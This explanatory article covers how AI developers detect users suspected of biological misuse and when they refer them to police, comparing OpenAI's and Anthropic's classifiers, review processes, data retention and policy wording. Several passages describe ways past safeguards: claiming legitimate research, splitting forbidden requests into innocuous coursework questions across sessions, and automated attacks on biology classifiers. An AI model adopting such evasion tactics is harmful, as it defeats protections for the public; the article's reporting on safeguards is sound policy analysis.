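# AI developers reporting users' suspected biological misuse to authorities

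## What does reporting a user for suspected biological misuse involve?

AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude and run them as online services on servers they control, so they can usually see what users type. Occasionally, a user makes a request that could help someone make, obtain or spread a harmful pathogen or toxin, which is called biological misuse. The developer then has to decide how to handle both the request and the user. Developers routinely refuse such requests, but going to the police is a much bigger step because it gives the state a person's name and private conversation based on what they typed.

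Developers have become more worried about biological misuse as their models have improved. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that chatbots can explain laboratory procedures and help when one goes wrong. In one test of troubleshooting virology protocols, a 2025 model did better than 94% of the experts. How much this would help an attacker is still disputed, because a novice must also obtain equipment and regulated materials and then do difficult work by hand. Anthropic (2026) wrote in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* that its 2025 models were well short of being able to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, but it no longer gives that assurance about its current models.

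### From a refusal to a call to the police

In an invented case, a man loses his job at a food-packing plant and spends several evenings complaining to a chatbot about his former managers. One night he writes that they all deserve to be ill, and asks how to grow a germ that could make everyone in a building sick. The model declines to help. The next evening he says he is taking a biology course and asks a series of narrower, more innocuous-sounding questions that seek the same information.

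Refusing a request withholds the answer but takes no action against the man who asked. According to *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (OpenAI, 2025), the company's model gives the general public high-level explanations without the detail a novice would need, and monitors on its products block any reply that looks unsafe. A block also triggers an automated review, and a human looks at the case when necessary. Classifiers, automated systems that score prompts or answers for signs of prohibited use, do much of the initial sorting. By the second evening, then, a member of staff might be reviewing both conversations.

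She could decide that the man was venting and send him a warning, or take a slightly stronger measure. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push*, reported that ChatGPT would be able to end a chat when someone appears to be fixating on violence, and that OpenAI might pause the account for a time after several such chats. OpenAI announced these steps for violence in general, but they would also suit the packing-plant man's case. However, a person with a real plan would learn from any warning that somebody is watching.

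A ban has the same drawback, and it also means the developer can no longer monitor him. He can go to a competitor or come back under another name. One operator whom Anthropic banned in May 2026 had regained access within days. Still, most cases end at about this point. OpenAI (2026) wrote in *Our commitment to community safety* that most of its enforcement, including bans for violence, happens directly between the company and the user, who can appeal.

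The developer can also investigate, before or after a ban. In this case, it could read the man's earlier conversations, check whether he has other accounts, and look for any sign that he has tried to buy something. It can then share intelligence, which means passing findings about a threat to governments or other companies, with or without identifying the user. For example, it might tell its competitors, without mentioning the man, that people have started to break a forbidden request into classroom questions.

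A referral is a report about an identified user or account that a developer makes to law enforcement on its own initiative. In a case of suspected biological misuse, it would probably contain the user's account details and the messages that worried the reviewer. For biology, OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it "may notify relevant law enforcement" in egregious cases, which does not commit it to doing so. Referrals in general are no longer rare. OpenAI made more than 200 in the third quarter of 2026, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026), but the company gave no baseline, so it is hard to tell whether the number is high.

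A developer need not take these measures in order of severity. It can ban a user without reporting him to anyone, or report him and leave his account open, for instance if police ask it not to alert him. The packing-plant man is a hard case because every option looks defensible. He has a grievance, has expressed a wish to hurt people, and changed his story after a refusal, but he may have enrolled in a biology course.

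### Who starts the disclosure, and whom it concerns

Police can obtain the man's chats without a referral. If his former employer complains about him and a judge signs a warrant, the developer has to hand over what the warrant covers. This is compelled disclosure, in which the government uses a warrant, court order or subpoena to require a company to provide information. The developer may have had no suspicion of its own. In a referral, the developer contacts the authorities unprompted and has to make its own judgement about the user.

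Between January and June 2026, OpenAI received 620 government requests for user records (account details such as name, payment and IP address), 146 for content (what the user and the model wrote) and 28 emergency requests, according to its *Trust & transparency* page. In the previous half-year, it received 224, 75 and 10. These requests cover every sort of investigation, so the figures don't show how often biology comes up. OpenAI also doesn't grant every request. In the second half of 2025, it disclosed data in response to 62 of the 75 content requests and one of the 10 emergency requests.

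The government starts an emergency request, while a developer starts a referral, though both can be urgent and involve a risk to someone's life. Whether a US developer may volunteer the same material depends largely on a legal exception for emergencies.

A report can concern either a particular person or a pattern of activity. Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 distinct research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable potential for harm. These findings describe what certain institutions are working on and how they get access to the models, which a government can use without knowing which user wrote which prompt. Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries when it published the findings.

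A mistaken report about a person may bring officers to a graduate student's door, whereas a mistake about a pattern wastes some analysts' time. Reporting a person is also harder to get right because the account holder may not have written the request. One account that Anthropic examined belonged to a reseller who passed on messages from more than a dozen unrelated customers. If the company had reported the account holder as the author of a particular request, it would have named the wrong person.

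### Dual use, and the comparison with a shooting

Much biological knowledge and research is dual use, meaning that it serves both beneficial and harmful ends. Several nations pursued botulinum toxin as a weapon, and doctors now use tiny amounts of it to treat migraines. Vaccine designers have to study how a virus causes disease and gets past the immune system, and an attacker might want to read the same papers.

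Anthropic contrasted this with an imaginary simple world in which every malicious user states a harmful purpose, so safeguards stop the request and the company reports the user. In practice, a capable attacker knows that developers are looking for misuse and presents the work as medicine or defence. The framing may even be sincere. The Soviet Union's biological weapons programme, Biopreparat, employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive research because nobody had told them the programme's overall goal. A developer who questioned one of those scientists at length could have received honest answers without learning anything about the weapons.

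A threat to shoot someone is easier to judge than suspected biological misuse, though still not easy. The reviewer looks for a target, a weapon and a time. OpenAI wrote that it contacts the police if a user's chats point to "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", and that it keeps its criteria flexible because a user may not spell out target, means and timing. Such gaps are normal in biological cases. There is often no named victim, since a pathogen that spreads has no particular target, and often no date. The means is a long course of laboratory work, each part of which has legitimate uses.

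Imminence is a poor test for reporting because a biological attack is slow to prepare. Someone could be serious about an attack for months without posing an imminent risk until close to the end, so a developer that waited for imminence would report very late or not at all. OpenAI's 2025 statement on biology may reflect this problem, since it refers to egregious cases and doesn't require imminence, although "egregious" is vaguer and leaves more to the reviewer. Slow preparation also gives the police more time than the hours they have when a man says he will shoot his managers tomorrow. If someone has only begun to read about microbes, there is time to find out who he is and whether he has access to a laboratory, and a visit may be enough.

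A user's claim to be doing legitimate research is weak evidence of intent, because an attacker can make it as easily as the many people for whom it is true. Bengio and colleagues note that researchers have got past chatbots' filters by making this claim. Open malice is more informative, but Anthropic regards it as evidence that the user is not very sophisticated, since they aren't hiding their intent. The users a developer can report with most confidence are therefore likely to be the less capable ones. Developers still shouldn't ignore them, because an unskilled person with a poison can kill somebody, and a more helpful model makes up for some of the missing skill.

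### Who the flagged users are

Hundreds of people have reportedly asked ChatGPT how to build biological weapons or make poisons since summer 2025 (The Decoder, *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*). That number doesn't show how many were serious. Reviewers see several quite different kinds of users, and a response that suits one can be useless or unfair for another.

Many are presumably just curious. They have watched a film about an outbreak or read about a poisoning and want to know whether it could really happen. They tend to ask bluntly because it has not occurred to them that the question might look bad, and a refusal is normally enough.

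People who test safeguards can look much worse, because their job is to behave as an attacker would. OpenAI knows about the experts it hires to try to break its protections, but others work independently. In 2023 the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who was trying to warn officials, asked ChatGPT to help him assemble a pathogen that could cause mass death. *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (The Star, 2026) reports that he then put the unassembled pieces into test tubes, and a colleague took them in a box to a White House meeting on biological risks. A reviewer with only the chat log would have seen an expert asking for a weapon of mass death. If investigators had then found the test tubes, the case against him would have looked even stronger.

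Students ask elementary questions about dangerous organisms because their courses cover them. A novice attacker would need to start with the same questions, so a developer may not be able to tell them apart from a single chat. The man from the packing plant says he is a student, and a developer has few ways to check.

Working scientists ask the most detailed questions, and the better a question is, the more alarming it can look to someone who sees only the topic. All five biological cases that Anthropic published in September 2026 involved working scientists, and the company said it was not asserting that they intended harm. A developer can learn more about such users from proof of their identity and workplace than from the wording of their prompts. Anthropic concluded from these cases that it can safely offer its strongest biological capabilities only through programmes for trusted users.

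Most readers who hear of a referral will think of a lone plotter. Such a person may have a grievance and little training, and police are well placed to deal with him because they can visit, search with a warrant, or find that he is angry but not planning an attack. A lone plotter with scientific training can pass for a working scientist, so his chats may never draw attention.

For state programmes, a report about a pattern of activity makes more sense than a report about one person. The user may be one employee among hundreds, in a country where the developer's local police have no power, and may not know what the work is for. Referring that person to the authorities achieves very little, but an intelligence agency may care a good deal about what the user's institute is studying.

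### What US law makes a crime

The main American offence is section 175 of title 18 of the US Code, *Prohibitions with respect to biological weapons* (2022). Subsection (a) makes it a crime to knowingly develop, produce, stockpile, transfer, acquire, retain or possess a biological agent, toxin or delivery system for use as a weapon, or to knowingly help a foreign state or any organisation to do so. It also covers attempts, threats and conspiracies to do these things. The maximum sentence is life imprisonment. Federal courts also have jurisdiction over offences committed abroad by or against a US national.

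Whether possessing a biological material is a crime depends almost entirely on its purpose. "For use as a weapon" includes having the material for anything other than "prophylactic, protective, bona fide research, or other peaceful purposes". A vaccine laboratory can thus lawfully keep a pathogen that someone without a peaceful purpose could be imprisoned for having. In the *Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act of 1989*, the US Congress added that it did not intend to restrict peaceful scientific research or development.

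Subsection (b) makes it an offence, punishable by up to 10 years in prison, to knowingly possess an agent, toxin or delivery system of a type or in a quantity that a peaceful purpose does not reasonably justify in the circumstances. The prosecutor need not show that the owner meant to use it as a weapon, and the Congressional Research Service, in *Biological and Chemical Weapons*, describes the prohibition as broader than the one in subsection (a). The offence does not cover an agent or toxin still in its natural environment, such as anthrax spores in the soil of a field.

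The core offences all involve an agent, toxin or device, and a person who has only asked a chatbot a question has none of these. That leaves attempt, conspiracy and threat. For an attempt, federal courts generally require proof that the person intended the crime and took a substantial step towards it, and a question that the model refused to answer would probably not qualify as such a step. A conspiracy requires an agreement with somebody else, and the law is unlikely to count software as the other party. As for a threat, the packing-plant man wrote that his managers deserved to be ill, but he did not say he would make them ill, and he wrote it where they would never see it.

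So a referral about him would give the police a lead but very probably no completed offence. They would want to know what he has bought and whether he can get into a laboratory. If he had ordered a dangerous culture under a false company name, the order could be the substantial step, and the chats would be evidence of why he wanted the culture.

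## How does a developer notice a suspicious user?

Automated systems screen the packing-plant man's messages, and nobody at the developer reads them in real time. The screening is mainly meant to block dangerous answers, and it finds dangerous people largely as a by-product.

### From the prompt to a reviewer

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September, describes two layers of screening. A fast classifier checks whether a conversation touches on a restricted field such as biology. If it does, a second model, trained to reason about OpenAI's safety rules, identifies what kind of threat the answer might pose and blocks it if the risk is high. For some riskier uses, OpenAI also monitors activity inside the model as it writes. If this activity suggests that harmful text is coming, the system pauses the answer while a separate check determines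 whether it can continue.

Anthropic handles flagged requests to its Fable models differently. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), a less capable model, Opus 5, answers any request that triggers the biology classifier. The user can see the switch, but the conversation stays open and they may continue it. In May 2026, Anthropic discovered a researcher who had exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, while classifiers restricted the work to the company's weakest models.

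A developer can learn little about a user from a single block. OpenAI may send an account that reaches a set risk threshold to a deeper automated review and, in certain cases, to a human reviewer. Repeated attempts to get practical help that the rules forbid can push an account over that threshold. The company can then monitor the account more closely, restrict it, suggest that the user apply to a programme for vetted researchers, or ban it. OpenAI also trained Astra with a second, more cautious setting that refuses a wider range of dual-use questions, so the packing-plant man might find ChatGPT unhelpful about microbiology without learning why.

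OpenAI's fullest account of human review concerns violence in general. In April 2026 OpenAI wrote that trained reviewers read a flagged conversation together with the surrounding messages and any pattern of behaviour over time, because software can miss intent and nuance. A reviewer can dismiss the case, find a breach of the rules, or pass it on. Cases with signs of serious real-world harm get a more thorough investigation, in which staff rate the overall risk against structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with the difficult cases. The company decides whether to notify the police only after this investigation.

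OpenAI's 2025 description of its biology monitoring also allows for investigating the user, but gives less detail about each stage. A behavioural expert can judge whether the man's anger suggests he has a plan, but someone also has to judge whether his questions make sense for a biology course. Neither description mentions a biologist among the reviewers.

A case can also start outside the company. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* page says the company responds to reports from users and other outsiders, so a relative who saw the man's screen could prompt a review even if no classifier had triggered one.

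One of Anthropic's published cases shows how a blocked request can lead to an investigation. In May 2026, its biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would alter a mosquito-borne virus. The classifier had blocked every related exchange, but Anthropic investigated further because the researchers appeared to be civilians and planned to do the work at a military institute. Its investigators then found a platform that served dozens of life scientists in regions where the company does not offer Claude.

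### What the classifiers catch, and how well

A biology classifier responds to a request's subject matter and to what an answer would reveal. Anthropic writes rules about restricted and permitted content, then trains the classifier on examples built from those rules. Restricted content includes clearly harmful requests and much legitimate professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design. Anthropic also adds a safety margin that covers requests that are very likely harmless. When Fable 5 came out, the margin was wide enough to block almost all biology. Anthropic narrowed it in August 2026, which cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85% in its tests.

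The revised classifier should now allow most questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology, which helps students but makes the packing-plant man harder to notice. Almost any classifier would flag his first message, about making a building full of people ill. His questions on the second evening look much more like the coursework that the revised classifier is meant to allow, and only the account's history shows the connection between the two evenings.

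OpenAI has made similar distinctions. Teran's *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards* describes a traffic-light scheme for an earlier product. Direct requests for help with a weapon were red and were blocked immediately. Yellow covered risky information with legitimate uses, which usually got a general answer, and green covered basic science. OpenAI gives approved life-science organisations some dual-use help that it denies the public, but it still monitors them and blocks the most dangerous categories.

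The best outside figures on accuracy come from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks. In its tests, Astra with safeguards in place refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse and allowed 95.3% of the benign ones. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 66.2% and 99%, so Astra correctly refuses more requests but also refuses more benign ones. These figures count evasive answers as refusals, and a refusal doesn't necessarily mean that the account was flagged.

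OpenAI's own test of the model's refusals, without the monitors, gave better results, with safety scores of 0.998 out of 1 on severe prompts and 0.970 on dual-use ones. The results evidently depend a lot on who writes the prompts. OpenAI tests its monitors separately on deliberately difficult examples, some taken from real traffic. None of these tests measures how often a flag in ordinary use points to someone dangerous, which also depends on how rare such people are.

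A mistake at Anthropic led to a rare count of high-risk transcripts among real conversations. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that, from May 2025 to April 2026, the company's biology classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. The same setting switched off logging for review. About 50,000 people had access. Anthropic later had a Claude model search every message they had sent, and it marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from people assigned to attack the safeguards. Staff read the 62 and found a handful of possibly dual-use conversations but no clearly concerning misuse. Contractors paid to write alarming prompts are not typical users, so the proportions would not hold for the public. The episode is better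 evidence that a developer can leave a large amount of traffic unmonitored for eleven months without realising it.

Determined attackers can also get past a working classifier. Anthropic built an automated system to attack its biology classifiers and compared it with outside testers competing for cash rewards. By October 2026, the system had matched or beaten the best human entry in all 24 comparisons, taking a day or two when the humans had taken weeks or months. An attacker who succeeds gets the answer and may also avoid the flag that would have alerted a reviewer.

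### Why weeks of behaviour matter more than one prompt

The main argument for looking at patterns is that a biological weapon takes a long time to make. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) estimates that a non-expert would probably need dozens of queries over weeks if not months. Teran reports that OpenAI reached much the same conclusion and therefore concentrated on detecting prolonged use. If the companies are right, someone planning an attack should leave a much longer record of suspicious queries than a curious person who asks one awful question. But Anthropic admits that it can't rule out someone getting a detailed plan in a single session and carrying it out alone.

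Separate requests can also look harmless when nobody reads them together. In a case unrelated to biology, Anthropic found that Claude had refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian spyware developer. The safeguards did less well when the user broke the work into small tasks and spread them over later sessions.

Classifiers that check conversations afterwards can be more accurate than live ones, because no user is waiting for an answer. Anthropic seems to have changed its mind about how much effort to put into this kind of monitoring. In February it said it had given it less priority because the results were not actionable enough. By June it was requiring business customers to let it store their conversations with its most capable models, so that it could search for misuse spread across many requests.

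A developer can also find clues in a user's account details. The researcher who sent thousands of messages had connected through rented servers in the United States to hide an unsupported location, and had signed up with a privacy-focused email service and an automatically generated username. Many people with nothing to hide do these things, so they are weak evidence alone, but they matter more when the same user has spent weeks asking about making a virus more dangerous.

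Investigators also look for other accounts that belong to the same person or group. Anthropic tied nine accounts to a team in Russia that was building software for attack drones. The team had used eight of the accounts only for ordinary freelance work, so a reviewer who checked one of those alone would have found nothing wrong. Shared payment details or IP addresses are obvious ways to connect accounts, but OpenAI says only that it uses a variety of signals and that its thresholds differ between products. It keeps some details of its safeguards private because attackers could use them.

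The packing-plant man has probably signed up under his own name and connected from home. His account would give the developer little more reason to suspect him, but it would make him easy to find. The most useful information in the account is the order of his messages across the two evenings.

### What the developer keeps

A reviewer can compare the conversations from the two evenings only if the developer has kept both. Anthropic already stores conversations on its consumer plans. From 9 June 2026, its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* extends storage to business customers who had previously opted out. Anthropic keeps their prompts and answers from its most capable models for 30 days, then deletes them automatically unless its safety systems have flagged them or the law requires it to keep them. Neither this policy nor OpenAI's moderation page gives a maximum period for keeping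 flagged chats. Anthropic's staff cannot read the stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled process, for example after a flag, and a log that the reviewers can't alter records each access.

Under this opt-out, called zero data retention, the developer does not store a customer's prompts and answers. Banks, hospitals and law firms want it because they handle other people's confidential information. Classifiers can still block a dangerous answer, but OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says that the company's existing systems judge each exchange separately and that staff cannot read the content. Anthropic keeps classifier results under its own zero data retention agreements, so it could count how often an account had triggered the classifiers even after the messages were gone.

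Customers disliked the 30-day rule, as Anthropic had expected. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes the company admitting that the rule could hurt its business, especially if competitors did not follow. OpenAI instead announced Private Safety Processing, a system that searches for patterns across conversations that stay on the customer's servers or under the customer's encryption keys. OpenAI learns the type and severity of a problem but cannot read the messages unless the customer chooses to share them.

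Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes an automated system that monitors data in the customer's own cloud storage and reports signs of biological or cyber misuse directly to the customer's staff. Until that system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5.1 with zero data retention, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*.

If a scientist at a drug company uses one of these systems to plan serious harm, the employer will be able to read the messages and identify who wrote them. The developer may have only a category of risk and the name of a corporate customer, which is little to base a referral on. A call to the police would more plausibly come from the employer. According to Axios, OpenAI's zero-retention controls do not cover its free and individual paid ChatGPT plans, so the packing-plant man does not have this privacy.

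### When the account does not lead to the person

A developer may have every message on file and still not know who wrote them, because many people use a model through another company's app, and the app's owner holds their names. OpenAI lets such companies attach a safety identifier to each end user's requests, so that OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the whole app. The identifier is optional and need not reveal who the person is. To report someone by name, OpenAI would probably have to ask the app's owner who they are or leave the police to find out.

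Resellers are much less helpful, because part of their service is hiding customers. The platform behind the grant application sent its traffic through American infrastructure and used a zero-retention service to conceal the content. If Claude would refuse a sensitive request, the platform could send it to a competitor's model instead, so Anthropic might see only the less suspicious part of a researcher's work.

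Account details may not identify the person responsible for the misuse. Anthropic describes an attacker who stole a company's access key and used it for about three weeks against other organisations. In such a case, the account details identify a victim. Banned users can also buy or invent new identities. Within weeks of being banned, the operator of the reseller platform was using ordinary consumer subscriptions registered to new identities. A referral based on those details could have given police the name of someone who did not exist or had never used Claude.

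## What do developers say they will report?

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic promises to report everyone it suspects of planning a biological attack. OpenAI comes closest, because it says it notifies the police of imminent violence, which would include an attack with a pathogen or toxin that the user seemed about to carry out. If a user is still reading and planning, both companies' wording allows them to make a report but doesn't commit them to it.

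### OpenAI's wording since 2025

OpenAI described its threshold for notifying law enforcement in three statements between June 2025 and April 2026, but only the first, a June 2025 post, deals with biology. In it, OpenAI wrote that it "may notify" law enforcement in egregious cases, without defining "egregious". The company was preparing for models that could meaningfully help people with only basic training to create a biological threat, and wrote that it would be unacceptable to wait for an attack before deciding which safeguards were sufficient. The post describes refusals, monitoring and security at some length, but covers notifying law enforcement in only half a sentence.

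OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) is mainly about users in mental distress, but it also covers threats to other people. When OpenAI's systems detect someone planning to harm others, they pass the conversation to a small team trained on the company's usage policies. The team can ban the account. If the team finds "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others", OpenAI "may refer it to law enforcement".

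OpenAI added that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. This exception affects toxin cases because someone who asks about a poison may intend to take it themselves. A reviewer would have to work out who the poison was for before deciding whether to call the police, even though the user may not say.

The August statement angered many people, and Al-Sibai collected their objections in *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement*. Some feared that armed police would make a mental health crisis worse. A public defender pointed out that criminal defence lawyers often write about crimes as part of their work. Al-Sibai asked how OpenAI would stop someone from impersonating an enemy and typing threats so that police go to the enemy's home. Such a hoax would be especially tempting with biology, since a message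 about a pathogen takes little effort to type and could bring a very large response.

Other critics predicted that OpenAI would widen its reporting under public and government pressure, and to some extent it did. By April 2026, a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, had drawn attention to which users the company reports. That month, OpenAI replaced "may refer" with "we notify" and changed the threshold from serious physical harm to "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". The new wording is firmer, but OpenAI's staff still decide whether a risk is imminent and credible, so the company can leave a borderline case unreported without breaking its commitment.

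The April statement lists weapons development among the uses OpenAI may prohibit but does not mention biology, so it seems to add to the 2025 biology statement rather than replace it. A user who is about to poison someone meets the April test, under which OpenAI says it notifies the police. But a user with an appalling plan that is a year from completion may meet only the 2025 test, under which OpenAI says it "may" notify them.

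OpenAI also alerts people other than the police. Since July, it has alerted parents who have linked their account to their teenager's if it deactivates the teenager's account over violence, according to *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026). It is working on similar alerts for paused accounts. A parent can look in a bedroom or ask about a parcel without a warrant, so if a 15-year-old keeps asking about poisons, alerting a parent may do more good than a referral to the police, and less damage if the suspicion is wrong.

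### What is known about the 200 referrals

OpenAI disclosed in a post on 30 October that it had made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo reports that the post does not identify the countries or agencies that received them, how many led to arrests or charges, or how many concerned threats to specific people rather than broader plots. It also gives no breakdown by type of harm, so the number of biological cases could be zero or several dozen.

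The total looks large beside the number of times governments ask OpenAI for users' messages. The figures on OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page average about 73 such requests a quarter in the first half of the year. Even if governments had doubled that rate over the summer, OpenAI would have sent out more referrals than it received requests for content. Police may therefore now get leads from ChatGPT more often through the company's reviewers than by demanding conversations themselves.

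OpenAI wrote that the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, and linked to two news reports as evidence. One concerned a cyberstalking case in Florida, and the other a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil, whom the authorities accused of discussing, over two months, plans to kill his son and attack police officers. OpenAI gave information about him to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The authorities held him for 54 days, then released him with an electronic bracelet and a ban on approaching his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty.

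The lawyer also argues that OpenAI gave investigators only the man's queries, without ChatGPT's replies. If so, this would matter even more in a biological case. A narrow technical question may look like evidence of private research when the user was only following up on something the model had just mentioned. The replies would also show whether the user had received any dangerous help, which the police would urgently want to know.

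In the same post, OpenAI promised a Community Safety Report every six months. The first, due in early 2027, will cover July to December 2026. It is supposed to contain anonymised examples, policy changes and "relevant data", but Rijo notes that OpenAI has not committed to publishing referrals by country or the number of bans. A count of biological referrals would also be useful, as would the share that police thought worth pursuing, although OpenAI could publish that share only if the police reported their findings to it.

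### What Anthropic forbids and what it may disclose

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* gives much more detail about banned biological work than about reports to the police. It bans designing, producing or acquiring biological weapons, and altering a biological agent to make it deadlier, easier to spread or harder to treat. Users who break these rules face a warning, limits on their account, suspension or termination. The weapons section does not mention reporting them to the authorities. Anthropic also tells users that a blocked answer does not by itself mean they have broken the policy, which should reassure scientists whose ordinary work triggers the classifiers.

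On child sexual abuse, the same policy is unequivocal: "we will report our findings to relevant authorities". US law requires online services to report child sexual abuse material they find, which partly explains the firmer wording. The evidence is also easier to judge. Anthropic's Transparency Hub (2026) lists 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearinghouse, in the first half of the year. Of these, 12,614 came from software that compares uploads with known illegal images, and 2,018 from a classifier that looks for new ones.

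Only 193 reports concerned conduct such as grooming, trafficking or an imminent risk to a child. A suspected biological plot is much more like these cases than the thousands of image matches, because someone has to infer the danger from a conversation. Matching questions against a database of forbidden ones could not replace that judgment. An unconditional promise to report biological misuse would therefore be much harder to keep, and would probably lead to many more mistakes.

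The hub also shows how often Anthropic reverses its bans. Between January and June 2026, Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and granted about 42,000 of them, or roughly one in ten. The bans cover every kind of violation, including use from unsupported countries, so the figures are little help in judging the company's accuracy on biology. A mistaken police visit, unlike a mistaken ban, can't be undone. The hub gives no figure for voluntary referrals to the police, so outsiders can't compare Anthropic with OpenAI on this point.

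Since 8 July 2026, Anthropic's privacy policy has allowed the company to share users' personal data, including conversations, with government authorities, police or other third parties if it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary for certain purposes. *Anthropic's new privacy policy*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, lists four: complying with the law or an enforceable government request, preventing serious harm to a person or property, dealing with fraud or other illegal activity, and enforcing Anthropic's terms or protecting rights and safety.

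The post objects that good faith now replaces a warrant. The new test looks easier to meet, but Anthropic could choose to volunteer data long before July. An early version of its *Privacy Policy* already allowed disclosure if the company determined this was "necessary to protect the health and safety of you or any other person". ConductAtlas, a site that analyses companies' terms, quotes the same words from a later version. The July policy requires only a good-faith belief that disclosure is reasonably necessary, and it explicitly mentions law enforcement and illegal activity. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* describes the change as adding clarity about when the company may share data with third parties.

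The July changes apply only to the Free, Pro and Max consumer plans, and business customers have separate terms. A privacy policy can't override the law, and a user's agreement to the terms may not settle whether US law lets a developer voluntarily share a conversation with authorities.

Anthropic came closer to a promise in its September 2026 report on misuse, writing that "we would report the users to the relevant authorities", but it was describing an imaginary world where malicious users state their aims. The sentence is decent evidence that the company would want to report someone who openly planned a biological attack. It gives little guidance on users whose intentions are unclear, who make up the real caseload. For them, Anthropic puts more weight on sharing intelligence. It argues that early insight into dual-use research gives governments time for advocacy and policy action, and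 mentions law enforcement only for "the most extreme cases".

According to ConductAtlas, Meta too may share information with law enforcement if it believes this is reasonably necessary to detect, prevent and address fraud and other illegal activity. Wording this broad could cover suspected biological misuse, but users couldn't tell from it how likely a report was.

Users may not know which company's rules apply to them. Anthropic found that the Chinese developers Moonshot and DeepSeek had silently forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 in ten days. Anthropic's classifiers could therefore have flagged people who thought they were using a Chinese chatbot and had never seen Anthropic's terms. With an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, the developer doesn't see users' messages, so it can't report them.

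### The two companies compared

The table sets OpenAI's statements on biology and violence beside Anthropic's rules for consumer accounts.

| | OpenAI on biology, June 2025 | OpenAI on violence, April 2026 | Anthropic, rules in force since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger for a report | An "egregious" case | An imminent and credible risk of harm to others | A good-faith belief that disclosure is reasonably necessary, for example to prevent serious harm |
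| "May" or "will" | "May notify" | "We notify" | May share; "will report" only for child abuse |
| Is biology named? | Yes | No | Yes in the ban on weapons, but not among the grounds for disclosure |
| Who decides? | Human reviewers handle flagged cases; no final decision-maker named | Trained reviewers, with mental health and behavioural experts for difficult cases | No decision-maker named |
| Is the user told? | No commitment | Told of a ban, with a right to appeal; no commitment for a referral | No commitment for a referral |
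| Published figures | None specific to biology | Over 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026, with no breakdown | Bans, appeals and child-safety reports, but no police referrals |

Developers have good reasons to keep their criteria for reporting somewhat vague. If OpenAI published an exact list of what makes a case egregious, an attacker could use it to stop just short of being reported. A precise rule would also oblige staff to report people they believed to be harmless.

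However, this vagueness also harms ordinary users. A virologist who discusses a dangerous pathogen every day at work can't tell from any of these policies how close she is to a referral, and may stop asking questions that would have helped her research. Developers could reassure her without showing attackers which messages trigger a review. They could name the people who make the final decision, say whether a biologist has to be among them, and publish the number of biological referrals each year.

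### Imminence and slow preparation

An imminence test works well for some biological cases. Suppose a user writes that he has a toxin in his kitchen and is having dinner with his ex-wife on Friday. He has a victim, a means and a date, so a reviewer can treat him much as she would treat a man with a gun. OpenAI's April wording covers his case, and the police would need to hear about him the day he writes.

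A strict test of imminence works much less well when someone still has to obtain and grow a pathogen. In one of Anthropic's cases, a researcher who exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks was planning experiments on bird flu. The researcher worked in a credible institution and probably had physical access to virus samples, but Anthropic judged the plan to be in its very early phases. Anthropic does not say that this researcher intended to kill anyone. However, someone with the same plan who did intend to kill would have looked just as far from an attack, and a reviewer applying the test strictly would have had to leave the case unreported.

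Anthropic can share intelligence even when it sees no evidence of an imminent threat. It gave government authorities its findings from one of its five biological cases, although it wrote that the five were not evidence of imminent biological threats.

Timing is also a problem because a developer probably sees the early stages of a plot best. People consult a chatbot while learning and planning, and perhaps again when an experiment fails, but they have much less reason to ask it about carrying a finished product into a building. By the time an attack is close, the user may have stopped using the chatbot, and the developer may have deleted any earlier messages that its systems didn't flag.

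OpenAI's flexible criteria solve only part of this problem. They let a reviewer infer from incomplete evidence that an attack is close, but they still require the violence to be imminent, so they don't cover an attack that the evidence clearly shows is months away.

OpenAI could interpret "imminent" more broadly, to include cases where the best chance of preventing the harm is about to disappear. Someone due to collect a dangerous culture tomorrow would then qualify, even if he needed another six months to use it, because the police would find it much harder to stop him once he had it. This seems a sensible reading for biology, but it stretches the ordinary meaning of the word, and nothing in the April statement suggests that reviewers use it.

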